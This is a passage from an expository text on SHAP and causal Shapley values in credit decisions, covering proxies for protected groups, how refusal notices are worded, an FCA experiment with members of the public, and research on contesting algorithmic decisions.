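How much a reader learns from a SHAP value therefore depends on what they already know about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. The definition starts with all the models the reader considers possible and keeps those that give the case its actual score. It then discards any that would have produced a different explanation. If this second step removes at least one model, the explanation is non-trivial. To be informative, the explanation must also make the remaining set of models less complex.

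The measure of complexity, called Rademacher complexity, is based on how well a collection of models can match random labels. For a collection F and n randomly chosen records, it is

R(F) = average of [ the highest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for any model f in F ]

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss, and f(xᵢ) is the model's score for record xᵢ. The average is over both the records and the coin tosses.

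With one record, the complexity is 1 if some of the remaining models give that person the highest possible score, 1, and others give the lowest, −1, because one of the models always matches the coin toss. The complexity is 0 if all the remaining models give the person the same score, because that score is multiplied by +1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages to 0. An informative explanation thus narrows down how the model might treat other people. Repeating the applicant's score would be perfectly accurate but trivial, because it would rule out nothing.

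Günther and colleagues apply this definition to interventional SHAP and assume that the values are exact, so sampling error does not affect the results. They prove that SHAP values are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but are informative if it must be a shallow tree.

Inputs measured on a fine scale, such as income in cents, help explain the difference between deep and shallow trees. SHAP uses the model to score hybrids that have the applicant's exact income and someone else's other details. A deep enough tree can treat a tiny range around that income differently from all other incomes, so it can produce almost any SHAP values for the applicant without changing the scores of people outside that range. A shallow tree has too few splits to do this for every input.

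"Informative" is a low standard, because any reduction in complexity counts. Suppose an adviser knows that both invented lenders use separate points for the three problems plus a joint effect for utilization and delinquency. The SHAP values then greatly narrow the possibilities, but they still don't show whether correcting the delinquency would help. However, an auditor usually knows more about a model than that it is some kind of tree. Many lenders' models also add up hundreds of shallow trees, and the result for a single shallow tree doesn't necessarily apply to such a sum.

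Günther and colleagues suggest two ways to make explanations more informative. The developer can disclose that the model is simple or robust in some specific way, or guarantee that the explanation holds for all cases close to the applicant's. For example, a lender might promise that higher credit utilization never lowers the estimated risk. This would rule out some odd models, but both invented lenders could truthfully make that promise. The applicant still wouldn't know whether correcting the delinquency would help.

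They also find it hard to imagine that current methods of this kind would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act without such additions. The mathematical result does not establish this, because Article 86 gives a person a right to the main elements of one decision, and an explanation could identify those correctly without revealing how the model treats anyone else. The result does support the narrower point that a person who receives only a list of SHAP values has little with which to check or contest it.

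### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorem that once an operator has defined exactly what it wants to know, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex explanation methods. In the example of the two lenders, running the model once more with the delinquency corrected answers the question that the SHAP values left unanswered.

To find out which inputs could reverse a refusal, a lender can proceed as follows:

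1. Choose a replacement value for each input or group of linked inputs, for example from an applicant who passed.
2. Replace one input or group at a time, run the whole system, including its policy rules, and record the decision.
3. Do the same for pairs, then for larger combinations, leaving out any that contain a combination already known to reverse the refusal.

With 20 inputs, this takes 20 runs for single changes, 190 for pairs and 1,140 for combinations of three. If the lender has sorted its inputs into six groups, there are only 63 combinations in total, so it can test them all. For 30,000 refusals a month, that is at most 1.89 million runs, which is manageable for most tree models.

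For the applicant with four problems and a cutoff of 0, this procedure would find three ways to reverse the refusal: correcting the credit history, correcting the utilization, or correcting delinquency and inquiries together. For the debt that appears in two records, it would find that correcting both records reverses the refusal, although correcting either one alone does not. If a lender stores these results next to the SHAP values, a reviewer can see when a factor has a positive SHAP value but appears in none of the smallest changes that would reverse the decision, as with recent inquiries at the three-input lender.

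The results apply only to the replacement values the lender tried. If replacing a utilization of 90% with 60% doesn't reverse a refusal, 30% still might. The procedure can also create impossible records if the lender hasn't grouped linked inputs. And changing the model's inputs is not the same as changing the applicant's circumstances.

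## Whether a SHAP value shows a cause in the world

Running the model again with one input changed doesn't show what would happen if the applicant changed her circumstances, because one action can change several inputs and may not improve her ability to repay.

The invented lender's score is −2 + 2U + D + UD + 0.4I, where U is high card utilization, D a past delinquency and I several recent credit inquiries. An applicant with high utilization and a delinquency but no recent inquiries scores 2. Changing only the utilization input lowers her score by 3 points, to −1. In real life, she might apply to several lenders for a new loan and use it to pay off the card. Her utilization would fall, but the applications would add inquiries, so her score would drop by only 2.6 points, to −0.6. She would also owe about as much as before, so her real risk of default might not change.

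A cause in the world is a fact about a person or their circumstances that, if changed, would change the model's inputs and therefore the decision. SHAP software works from the model and some records, neither of which contains information about which facts cause others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three misreadings of SHAP values from published applied papers: that an input caused the prediction, that raising the input by one unit would change the prediction by the input's SHAP value, and that one input matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. None of these follows from a standard method without strong assumptions about how the data came about, so a causal claim needs its own explicit causal model.

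### A postcode that stands in for group membership

In this invented example, a model reads only the applicant's postcode area, P, which is 1 or 0. The score equals P, and a higher score means a higher estimated risk. G is 1 for members of a religious congregation and 0 for everyone else. Half of all people have P = 1, half have G = 1, and G equals P for 90% of people.

An applicant with G = P = 1 scores 1. The average score is 0.5, so the applicant's SHAP values must sum to 0.5. An auditor includes both G and P in the SHAP calculation, although the model does not use G.

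| What is known about the applicant | Average score, interventional SHAP | Average score, conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only P | 1 | 1 |
| Only G | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where G alone is known. Interventional SHAP then draws postcodes from everybody, half of whom have postcode 1, while conditional SHAP draws them from members of the congregation, 90% of whom have postcode 1.

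If G comes first, it adds 0 in the interventional calculation and 0.4 in the conditional one. If G comes after P, it adds 0 in both. Averaging the two orders gives G a value of 0 with interventional SHAP and 0.2 with conditional SHAP. P gets the rest, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively.

### The case for interventional SHAP

Janzing and colleagues would choose 0.5 and 0. They distinguish a person's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The two normally match, but an analyst can change a number without changing the person. The numbers mechanically cause the output, and setting one leaves the others as they were. The other numbers should therefore come from their usual joint distribution, which is how interventional SHAP fills them in.

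The calculation then requires no knowledge of how postcode and membership are related in the world, and Janzing and colleagues make no claim about that relationship. They point out that the attribute a model predicts may even be a cause of the inputs. For instance, somebody heading for default may run up a card balance before defaulting.

This is a good argument when the question is what the model does with its inputs. A developer who saw a conditional value of 0.2 for G might search the code for a variable that isn't there. But a regulator who wants to know how the model treats members of the congregation can't find out from the interventional value of zero. Members have an average score of 0.9, and everyone else averages 0.1.

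### Objections to both kinds

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP as a catch-22. Conditional SHAP can help diagnose redlining, in which a lender avoids certain neighborhoods and therefore the people who live there, because it gives a value to characteristics that the inputs reveal. But the values depend on which characteristics the auditor lists, so two fairness audits of the same model can reach different figures if a sensitive characteristic has a perfect substitute among the inputs.

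The postcode example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the auditor also lists an exact copy of either P (such as a branch code) or G.

| Characteristics listed | Conditional SHAP, membership in total | Conditional SHAP, postcode in total |
|---|---|---|
| P and G | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| P, a copy of P, and G | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| P, G, and a copy of G | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The model, the applicant and her score are the same in every row. Someone who wanted membership to look unimportant could add the branch code.

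A method labelled "conditional" may still not credit G. Kumar and colleagues note that path-dependent TreeSHAP can't credit a variable that has no effect inside the model, because the trees hold no information about variables they don't use. An auditor who ran it on the postcode model would get 0 for G.

Interventional SHAP runs the model on unrealistic hybrid records, and an operator can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic records but behaved differently on the hybrids that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair. An interventional SHAP value of zero is therefore weaker evidence when the operator has a reason to hide how its model works.

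Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are poorly suited as a general measure of importance. Their examples support this conclusion but don't refute Janzing and colleagues on the narrower question of what a model that wasn't designed to deceive does with its inputs.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, bring the relations between real characteristics into the calculation. They keep the Shapley formula and define the average score as

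v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here f(X) is the model's score and E is an average. The "do" means that someone sets the characteristics in S to the applicant's values in the world, instead of observing them. Setting a characteristic changes whatever that characteristic affects but does not change its causes.

In the postcode example, everything depends on what would happen to people's postcodes if someone made them members.

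| How membership and postcode are related | Average score if G is set to 1 | Value of G | Value of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| G affects P (landlords elsewhere turn members away) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| P affects G (people join the nearest congregation) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Family background affects both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| G and P affect each other | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

All four situations can produce the same data, so no amount of data on G and P alone could show which row is right.

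Where G gets 0.2, the whole value is an indirect effect through the postcode. Heskes and colleagues split each causal value into a direct and an indirect part, and show that interventional SHAP contains only direct effects. Interventional SHAP therefore assigns zero to a root cause that acts only through other inputs.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On both October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. Interventional SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, mostly in terms of temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The causal values, which allow for the effect of season on weather, attributed part of the prediction to season and differed between the days. The causal values look sensible here, but there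 was no correct answer to compare them with, and Heskes and colleagues say user studies are still needed.

One variant averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If G affects P, membership's share doubles to 0.4 and postcode gets 0.1. Heskes and colleagues think this asymmetric version may suit events with a clear order in time. However, declaring an order can change the values even when the inputs are unrelated. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input normally gets 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.5.

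#### The causal knowledge required

Heskes and colleagues accept that hardly anyone has a complete causal model, so their method instead requires a partial order, which states which groups of characteristics come before which others. For characteristics in the same group, the analyst must also say whether they are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect each other. The rest comes from data. In the bike example, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather.

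A lender might put age before income, and income before card utilization and late payments. Each placement is a causal claim that somebody has to defend. Utilization and late payments are hard to order, because a full card can lead to missed payments and a missed payment can lead to more borrowing. The software in the paper also assumes that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, which poorly describes yes-or-no inputs such as a past delinquency.

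### Recent estimates and their errors

Later papers often call these quantities do-Shapley values. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) introduces them with the example of an employee's salary, which depends on age, education and seniority. Interventional SHAP leaves out the effect of a degree on seniority. Conditional SHAP includes that effect, but also treats a degree as if it could change the employee's age.

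Their method starts from a known causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It trains one model of the whole graph on the data and simulates every intervention in the formula. They tested it on artificial data, where they could compute the correct values, and repeated the test 30 times. Models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a simple linear model did poorly. Interventional SHAP was far from the correct values, as expected, because it measures something else. In a separate run with 100 variables and simple linear relations, the average error was only 0.00027, but explaining one case took about 21 minutes.

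Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, reduce the computation. If membership affects the score only through the postcode, setting membership changes nothing once the postcode is set. The groups of characteristics {P} and {P, G} therefore have the same average, which the software needs to compute only once. By finding all such overlaps, the method can give exact values for a given graph. Witter and colleagues also prove that the data and the graph determine all the do-Shapley values if and only if they determine the effect of each single characteristic. An analyst can check this condition before training anything.

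Once the method had covered every distinct group, its errors fell to the level of rounding. But real datasets don't come with a known causal graph, so Witter and colleagues learned graphs from the data and treated them as correct. The reported errors therefore measure only how accurately the method computes its values from the assumed graph. Witter and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong graph to future work, and Parafita and colleagues warn that their own method is sensitive to one.

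Extending the postcode example shows how much uncertainty can remain after a perfect calculation. Suppose membership affects where people live, and unrecorded family background affects both membership and where people live. The check on single characteristics then fails for G. Members with P = 1 make up 45% of people, and members with P = 0 make up 5%. The other 50% are not members, and the data don't show where they would live if they were. The average score if everyone were a member could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95, so the value of G lies somewhere between −0.025 and 0.225, and even its sign is unknown.

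#### Learning the graph from the data

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical tests to discover the graph, assuming that no hidden variables affect the data. In one simulation, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink more coffee, but coffee has no effect on the risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee a value of 1.95, and the paper's method gave it 0.

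In a second simulation, diet and sleep affect the risk of heart disease through body mass index. Their method did less well here, assigning diet 0.24 against a reference value of 0.55, and sleep 2.24 against 3.64. The reference values came from running SHAP on a smaller set of inputs, so they are not an independent ground truth either.

The zero for coffee correctly shows that coffee does not affect the disease, but it is misleading about the model. KernelSHAP's value of 1.95 indicates that the trained model did use coffee to predict the risk. The method from Ng and colleagues gives zero to every input with no path to the real outcome in the graph, even if the model uses that input. A lender that used this method to explain a refusal could leave out the input that raised the applicant's score.

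*cc-Shapley* (2026), another causal version, assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph, so the method doesn't have to guess it. According to the paper itself, a valid graph is usually hard to obtain and often requires expert knowledge. The method also needs two fitted models for each input and each combination of other inputs, so the number of models quickly becomes too large.

A lender or auditor who reports causal Shapley values should therefore compute them under every causal graph that an informed critic might propose, and report the range. In the simple postcode example, the range for membership is 0 to 0.2.

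### When an excluded characteristic has a value of zero

Lenders commonly leave characteristics such as religion out of their models. If an auditor still lists such a characteristic, interventional SHAP gives it a value of zero for every applicant. This shows that the model doesn't use the characteristic as an input, which the list of inputs would also show.

If the lender in the postcode example refuses everyone with P = 1, it refuses 90% of the congregation's members and 10% of other people, but membership still has an interventional SHAP value of zero in every case. The postcode is a proxy, an input that stands in for something the model doesn't read.

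In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) treat common definitions of fairness as different answers to what it means for a characteristic not to matter. These definitions give different results when applied to the postcode model.

| Test | What must be zero | Result for the postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| No direct use | The change in score when only the input G changes | Passes |
| Demographic parity | Any statistical link between membership and score | Fails: the averages are 0.9 and 0.1 |
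| Proxy fairness | What an input reveals about membership beyond the other inputs | Fails: postcode predicts membership for 90% of people |
| Counterfactual fairness | The effect on the score of changing membership in the world | Fails if G affects P, passes if P affects G |

A SHAP value of zero corresponds at most to the first test. To check for proxies, an auditor can compare scores and refusal rates between groups, and can train a separate model to predict group membership from the inputs. It is safer to use all the inputs together. If the lender's model used both the postcode and a branch code that duplicates it, each would pass the proxy test, because neither adds information about group membership once the other is known.

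A gap between groups is evidence of influence through proxies, but it doesn't show why the gap exists or whether it is unlawful. Raskutti and colleagues discuss another definition, equalized odds, which compares members with other people who had the same actual outcome, such as repaying. This comparison can show whether the lender scores members who repay more harshly than others who repay, but lenders often lack the data on repayment and religion it requires.

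### Advice on changing one's circumstances

An input can have a large SHAP value because it is a symptom of the real problem. The following invented figures describe 1,000 borrowers, some of whom recently lost income. Borrowers with high and low utilization default equally often, both among those who lost income and among those who did not.

| | Borrowers | With high utilization | Who default |
|---|---|---|---|
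| Lost income | 200 | 160 | 40 (20%) |
| Steady income | 800 | 80 | 20 (2.5%) |

A model that reads only utilization would correctly predict a 14.2% risk for borrowers with high utilization and 3.4% for the rest. The average risk is 6%, so high utilization has a SHAP value of 8.2 percentage points. If a borrower pays down her card, her predicted risk falls from 14.2% to 3.4%, but her real risk stays at 20% if she lost income, or at 2.5% if she didn't.

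If the lender advised all its borrowers to pay off their cards and they did, everyone would score 3.4% but 6% would still default, so the model would underestimate the risk. In reality, paying off a card may well lower someone's risk, because it lowers the monthly payments. But the SHAP value would be 8.2 points whether or not it did, so it cannot show whether paying off a card lowers risk.

A SHAP value may not even show the direction in which to change an input. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², higher scores are better, and x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with x = 1 has the best possible score, 2, and the average score is 0, so x has a SHAP value of 2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, but they might think that raising x would help, because its SHAP value is large and positive and x is already above average.

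An applicant also cannot reduce her age or undo a delinquency, and she may not want to move to another postcode area to get a loan. SHAP divides the score among all the inputs, whether or not she can change them. Kumar and colleagues contrast it with methods that search for a better outcome by varying only the characteristics a person can change.

Causal Shapley values for the real outcome would come closer to useful advice, but they describe averages. Parafita and colleagues note that their values explain the expected outcome after someone sets the characteristics to given values, which usually differs from what happened to a particular person. Explaining that person's actual outcome would take a different calculation, which they leave for later work.

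### What evidence would support each claim

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't read membership | The list of inputs and the code, and a test that changes only that input |
| Membership has no influence through proxies | Similar scores and refusal rates across groups, and a failed attempt to predict membership from all the inputs |
| Membership affects people's scores by way of their postcode | A causal graph, separate evidence for its arrows, and results under rival graphs |
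| Paying down the card would lower this applicant's score | A new run of the system with every input that the payment would change |
| Paying down the card would lower her risk of default | A randomized trial, or a study that accounts for common causes such as lost income |
| She can make the change | Facts about her, such as her savings, and about how long entries stay on her file |

In the second row, similar scores are strong evidence but not complete proof, because two opposite influences could cancel out in the averages.

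Randomization gives the most convincing evidence for claims about real risk. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a characteristic is assigned purely at random, it has no statistical link with the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect. A lender could offer a random half of its borrowers help paying down their cards and compare the two halves' default rates a year later. This would show the effect of the offer on everyone who got it, including people who turned it down, but only for the changes that took place in the trial.

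Lenders cannot assign people to a religion at random, so a claim that membership affects scores has to be based on a causal graph and evidence for its arrow from membership to postcode, such as records of landlords turning members away.

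## Turning SHAP values into reasons that people can use

A credit model may produce hundreds of SHAP values for one applicant, but a refusal notice usually has room for about four reasons. The lender therefore needs a rule for turning the values into reasons that software can apply to every refusal. A bad rule can produce misleading reasons even when the SHAP values are correct.

### From SHAP values to a short list

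In an invented example, a lender declines applicants who score above 0.5 in log-odds of default, and one applicant scores 2.0. Her SHAP values explain how her score differs from the average for a reference group of applicants who only just passed. That average is 0.1, so her SHAP values add up to 1.9.

| Input | SHAP value | Group | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 30 days late | 0.5 | Late payments | 0.9 |
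| Payments over 90 days late | 0.4 | | |
| Recent applications for credit | 0.6 | Recent applications | 0.6 |
| Age of oldest account | 0.4 | Length of credit history | 0.4 |
| Card balance | 0.8 | Card debt | 0.3 |
| Card limit | −0.6 | | |
| Card utilization | 0.1 | | |
| Income | −0.3 | Income | −0.3 |

The lender can get from this table to a notice in five steps:

1. Combine linked inputs into groups. (The totals here are simple sums, which is correct only if no joint effect involves more than two inputs.)
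2. Drop the groups that count in her favor, in this case income.
3. Rank the rest by size.
4. Cut the list to a few.
5. Put each remaining group into words, using the facts in her file.

The first two steps have to come in this order. If the lender dropped the favorable values first, it would lose the −0.6 for her high card limit. Card debt would then total 0.9 and tie for first place, when it should come fourth. If the lender skipped the grouping, card balance would come first and late payments would be split between two lower places.

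It is not obvious how many reasons to give. The four adverse groups add up to 2.2, and the top two make up 68% of that and the top three 86%. A lender that always gives four reasons would include card debt, although it is only a third of the size of the leading reason. A lender that stops at 80% of the total would give three. Neither rule takes the approval cutoff into account, so it would help to run the system again with the listed factors changed, to check that they could have reversed the refusal.

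Lenders usually want standard phrases, but these can be wrong for a particular person. "Credit history too short" is a natural phrase for the third group, but the simulated applicant described earlier had an account more than 24 years old, and its age still counted against them. The software should compare the applicant's value with the reference before it picks a phrase, and send any surprising case to staff.

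### Three ways to word the same refusal

The first invented notice is accurate but useless:

> Your score was 2.0, compared with a reference of 0.1. The main contributions were late payments (+0.9), recent applications (+0.6) and length of credit history (+0.4).

Every number is correct, but the applicant can't tell which payments the lender means, so she can't check whether they were late or even hers. She probably doesn't know what 0.9 means either.

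The second is easier to read but overclaims:

> We declined your application because your late payments make you likely to default. If you pay on time for a year, we will approve you.

SHAP values don't show that late payments cause default. The promise in the second sentence is also unfounded, because nobody has run the system on her file as it might look in a year, and by then the lender may have a different model.

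A more useful notice would give her facts that she can check:

> We declined your application because your risk score was above our limit. Compared with applicants who only just passed, these entries raised your score the most:
>
> - two late card payments, one due in March 2026 (over 90 days late) and one due in July 2026 (over 30 days late)
> - five applications for credit since April 2026
> - your oldest account, which you opened in November 2025
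>
> These entries come from your credit file. The next page lists all the information the model used. If any of it is wrong or we have missed something important, please tell us and we will review your application.

This version describes effects on the score and makes no claim about what causes default. It leaves out the SHAP values, which the lender can keep in its own records. Experiments would need to test whether real applicants would use it well.

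### The UK experiment on credit explanations

The best evidence on how the public uses such explanations comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested four types of explanation on 8,860 UK adults, whom they recruited through an online panel. The software assigned each participant at random to one type:

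- **Data-centric:** all the information available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants and the source of each item, but nothing about which items mattered.
- **Features-based:** only the items that the algorithm used, with their importance and whether each one helped or hurt the application.
- **Combination:** the items the algorithm used, with their importance and direction as well as the averages and sources.
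- **Combination plus rule:** the same, with the exact rule behind the decision.

Participants imagined themselves as the applicant in five fictional credit card applications. For each one, they saw the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation. They knew that the profile was correct and that the algorithm could make mistakes. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for each correct answer.

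One approval and one rejection were correct, but the other three rejections were mistakes. In one, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and did not take into account the applicant's income of £180,000 and low card use. In the last, it left out an income of £280,000.

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) contains the wording of the notices. For the correct rejection, the data-centric table had six rows, including income and card limit. The features-based table had only one row, which listed the applicant's four debt collection accounts as the "most important" information and as having decreased the likelihood of approval.

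The table below gives the results for the data-centric group and the difference from them, in percentage points, for each of the others.

| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
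| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one item | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

(The first row is the average share of correct judgments across the five decisions.)

Almost everyone spotted the wrong data, and the shorter tables shown to the features-based and combination groups helped slightly. But people who learned how the algorithm reached its decision were worse at noticing that its logic was bad, even though they felt more confident. The rule was particularly harmful, since adding it to the combination cut the share of people who challenged the algorithm's reliance on one item from 71% to 59%.

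Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the logic of a decision check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. The effect of the rule supports this, because the rule was the only difference between the last two groups. Part of the gap between the data-centric group and the others also has a simpler explanation. The data-centric table listed the applicant's income beside the average for past applicants. The other tables left out items the algorithm had ignored, including income, so their readers could find it only in the profile.

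The overall scores deserve less attention than the separate rows. Three of the five decisions were wrong, a far higher share than a lender would want. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every rejection without reading anything would have scored 80%, more than the average in three of the four groups. Decisions counted as wrong if they disagreed with a simplified model that the researchers had built from credit files. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none.

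The features-based table is the closest of the four to a notice based on SHAP values, but it used words such as "most important" and contained no SHAP values or charts. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about SHAP notices. They suggest that a list of leading reasons helps people find mistakes in the listed items but may distract them from what is missing. This is the main argument for attaching the full list of inputs, as the third notice above does.

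Participants also answered questions about how the lender used the algorithm. Every notice stated that the tool didn't make decisions on its own and only helped staff find riskier applications. Even so, only 46% of the data-centric group picked the correct description of its role, as did 34% of those who also saw the rule. A lender that has to explain its system's role can't assume that one plain sentence in a notice will be enough.

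### What legal experts thought of SHAP charts

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common explanation methods met the GDPR's requirements. They contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire. The researchers then held six interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts played the part of a bank's in-house legal consultant. The bank's model, trained on German credit data, had refused two customers, one correctly and one by mistake. All the experts saw a chart of average SHAP values for the whole model, which the study calls global SHAP. Each also saw two of the following three explanations of the individual decision:

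- local SHAP, meaning charts of the SHAP values for that customer
- DiCE, a table of similar customers who would have received a different decision
- LORE, one rule that describes why the model refused the customer and another that describes what would have changed the result

The global chart did worst. The experts found it hard to understand and of little use to a customer who wants to contest a refusal, mainly because it contained nothing about that customer. Górski gives the example of a model in which income carries half of the overall weight but credit history decides a particular case. Yet he reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only overall weights, and that an Austrian court took a similar view. The Amsterdam ruling came in 2023, before the EU Court's 2025 judgment in the phone contract case, which concerned how the company had used the customer's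 own data.

The experts split evenly on whether local SHAP would let a customer contest the decision, and a small majority thought it gave too little information about the reasons. They largely agreed that it was inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Several would have preferred plain text to a chart. One thought that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because the chart would at least show them where to ask questions.

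A small majority of the experts considered DiCE suitable for contesting a decision, but even they found it inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness. Views on LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to fairly clear. The experts' answers differed little between correct and incorrect refusals. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

Only nine experts took part, of whom eight saw local SHAP and four saw LORE, so small majorities mean very little. They judged charts with short descriptions rather than finished notices, and no customers took part. Still, if specialists in this field struggle with a SHAP chart, a bank has little reason to expect its customers to understand one.

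Górski thinks better presentation alone would not solve the problem. He argues that nobody expects a judge to explain a ruling by describing their brain activity, and that a court relying on an expert witness has to give reasons that connect the facts with the rules, not just state that the expert decided. By this standard, a bank would have to say that late payments raised the score and also explain why they justify a refusal under its lending policy. SHAP values can help to identify the facts in such an argument, but someone at the bank has to supply the reasoning that connects them with the policy.

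### Explanations for professional reviewers

Fraud analysts and caseworkers have more training than applicants and see many more explanations, but early trials suggested that this doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues gave fraud analysts real transactions to review. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data with the score and an explanation from SHAP or one of two other methods. They were most accurate, but also slowest, with the data alone. When they saw the score, adding an explanation improved their accuracy.

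Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work, and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, since models and review tools have changed, but their disagreement still shows how much the result can depend on the design of the trial. An operator that wants to know whether SHAP values help its reviewers should test them on its own cases, with one comparison group that sees no score and another that sees the score without SHAP values.

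Reviewers may also defer to a system they can't question. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families and officials accepted the results because the computer had produced them. SHAP values might have given those officials something to question. But the FCA results suggest that an explanation can also make a bad rule look reasonable.

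### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

A person who is refused may want to qualify next time, or to challenge a refusal they believe was a mistake. Researchers call the first recourse and the second contestability. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that explanations of a model's behavior do not by themselves give anyone sufficient grounds to overturn a decision.

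They start from the lender's own standards. Suppose a lender wants to refuse anyone whose probability of default is above a limit τ. If p(x) is the true probability for people with inputs x, the correct decision given those inputs is to refuse when p(x) > τ. The lender has only an estimate of p and a record of x, and either may be wrong. To overturn a refusal on these grounds, the applicant has to show that the correct decision *for her* would have been an approval.

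Now suppose she learns that the lender would have approved someone whose card utilization was 50% instead of her 52%, with everything else the same. She might reasonably object that such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake with one of them, but that mistake could be approving the other person, so her refusal may still be correct. She could also be wrong, because a small difference can justify a different decision. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

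Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods. One is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of records close to the case. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan improves the applicant's chances, the model's estimate of someone's risk is probably wrong, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. The other is Anchors, the if-then rules described earlier, which can reveal a wrong decision nearby but not which applicant it affected. Both proofs assume that the person's intuition about how lending should work is correct. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so evidence of a nearby mistake is weak.

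The proofs don't cover SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues mention only that Shapley values computed by comparing the case with others that got the opposite outcome would do no better, because they rely on the model's results for records far from the case. The same objection applies to interventional SHAP with a broad reference group, because its hybrid records may also be far from the case.

#### Evidence that could overturn a decision

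Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough.

The first is disagreement between equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender repeats its training process 100 times, and 70 of the models refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Then 30 of the models are wrong if she should be refused, and 70 are wrong if she should be approved. A model picked at random from this process therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, provided that her inputs are accurate and the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

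This information is useful, but it is a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it. The 30% is a minimum, and it is the same whether 70 models refuse her or 70 approve her, so the calculation can't show which decision is correct. A lender that already retrains its model to test the stability of its reasons could get these figures with little extra work.

The second kind is an incorrect input. If the applicant proves that a recorded late payment wasn't hers, and the system approves her once the lender corrects the record, the lender can't defend the refusal without disputing its own model. To find such errors, people need to see the information the lender used and have a way to test corrected values.

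The third is a relevant fact that the model did not use. For example, a student whose work software flags as cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But a lender rarely has a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

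#### When the model's behavior is itself the problem

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, under which information is a basis for contesting a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. An explanation can therefore be useful without proving an error. A surprising reason in a notice, for example, may be enough for the lender to review the file.

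They also discuss discrimination, where the model's behavior can be the main evidence. If a hiring system rejected a candidate but would have selected him if he had been white, he has a strong complaint even if the system predicted his performance accurately. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside, so the two papers are compatible. An explanation can show that a system used something it shouldn't have, even when it can't show that the system misjudged the person.

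A person who contests a decision often has to add facts of their own to the explanation. Huang and Grote describe Kyle Behm, an applicant for low-skill service jobs who complained about personality tests. He had to show that better test results would have got him an interview, that his bipolar disorder explained his results, and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the last point. An explanation is useful in such a case because it shows the person which facts to bring.

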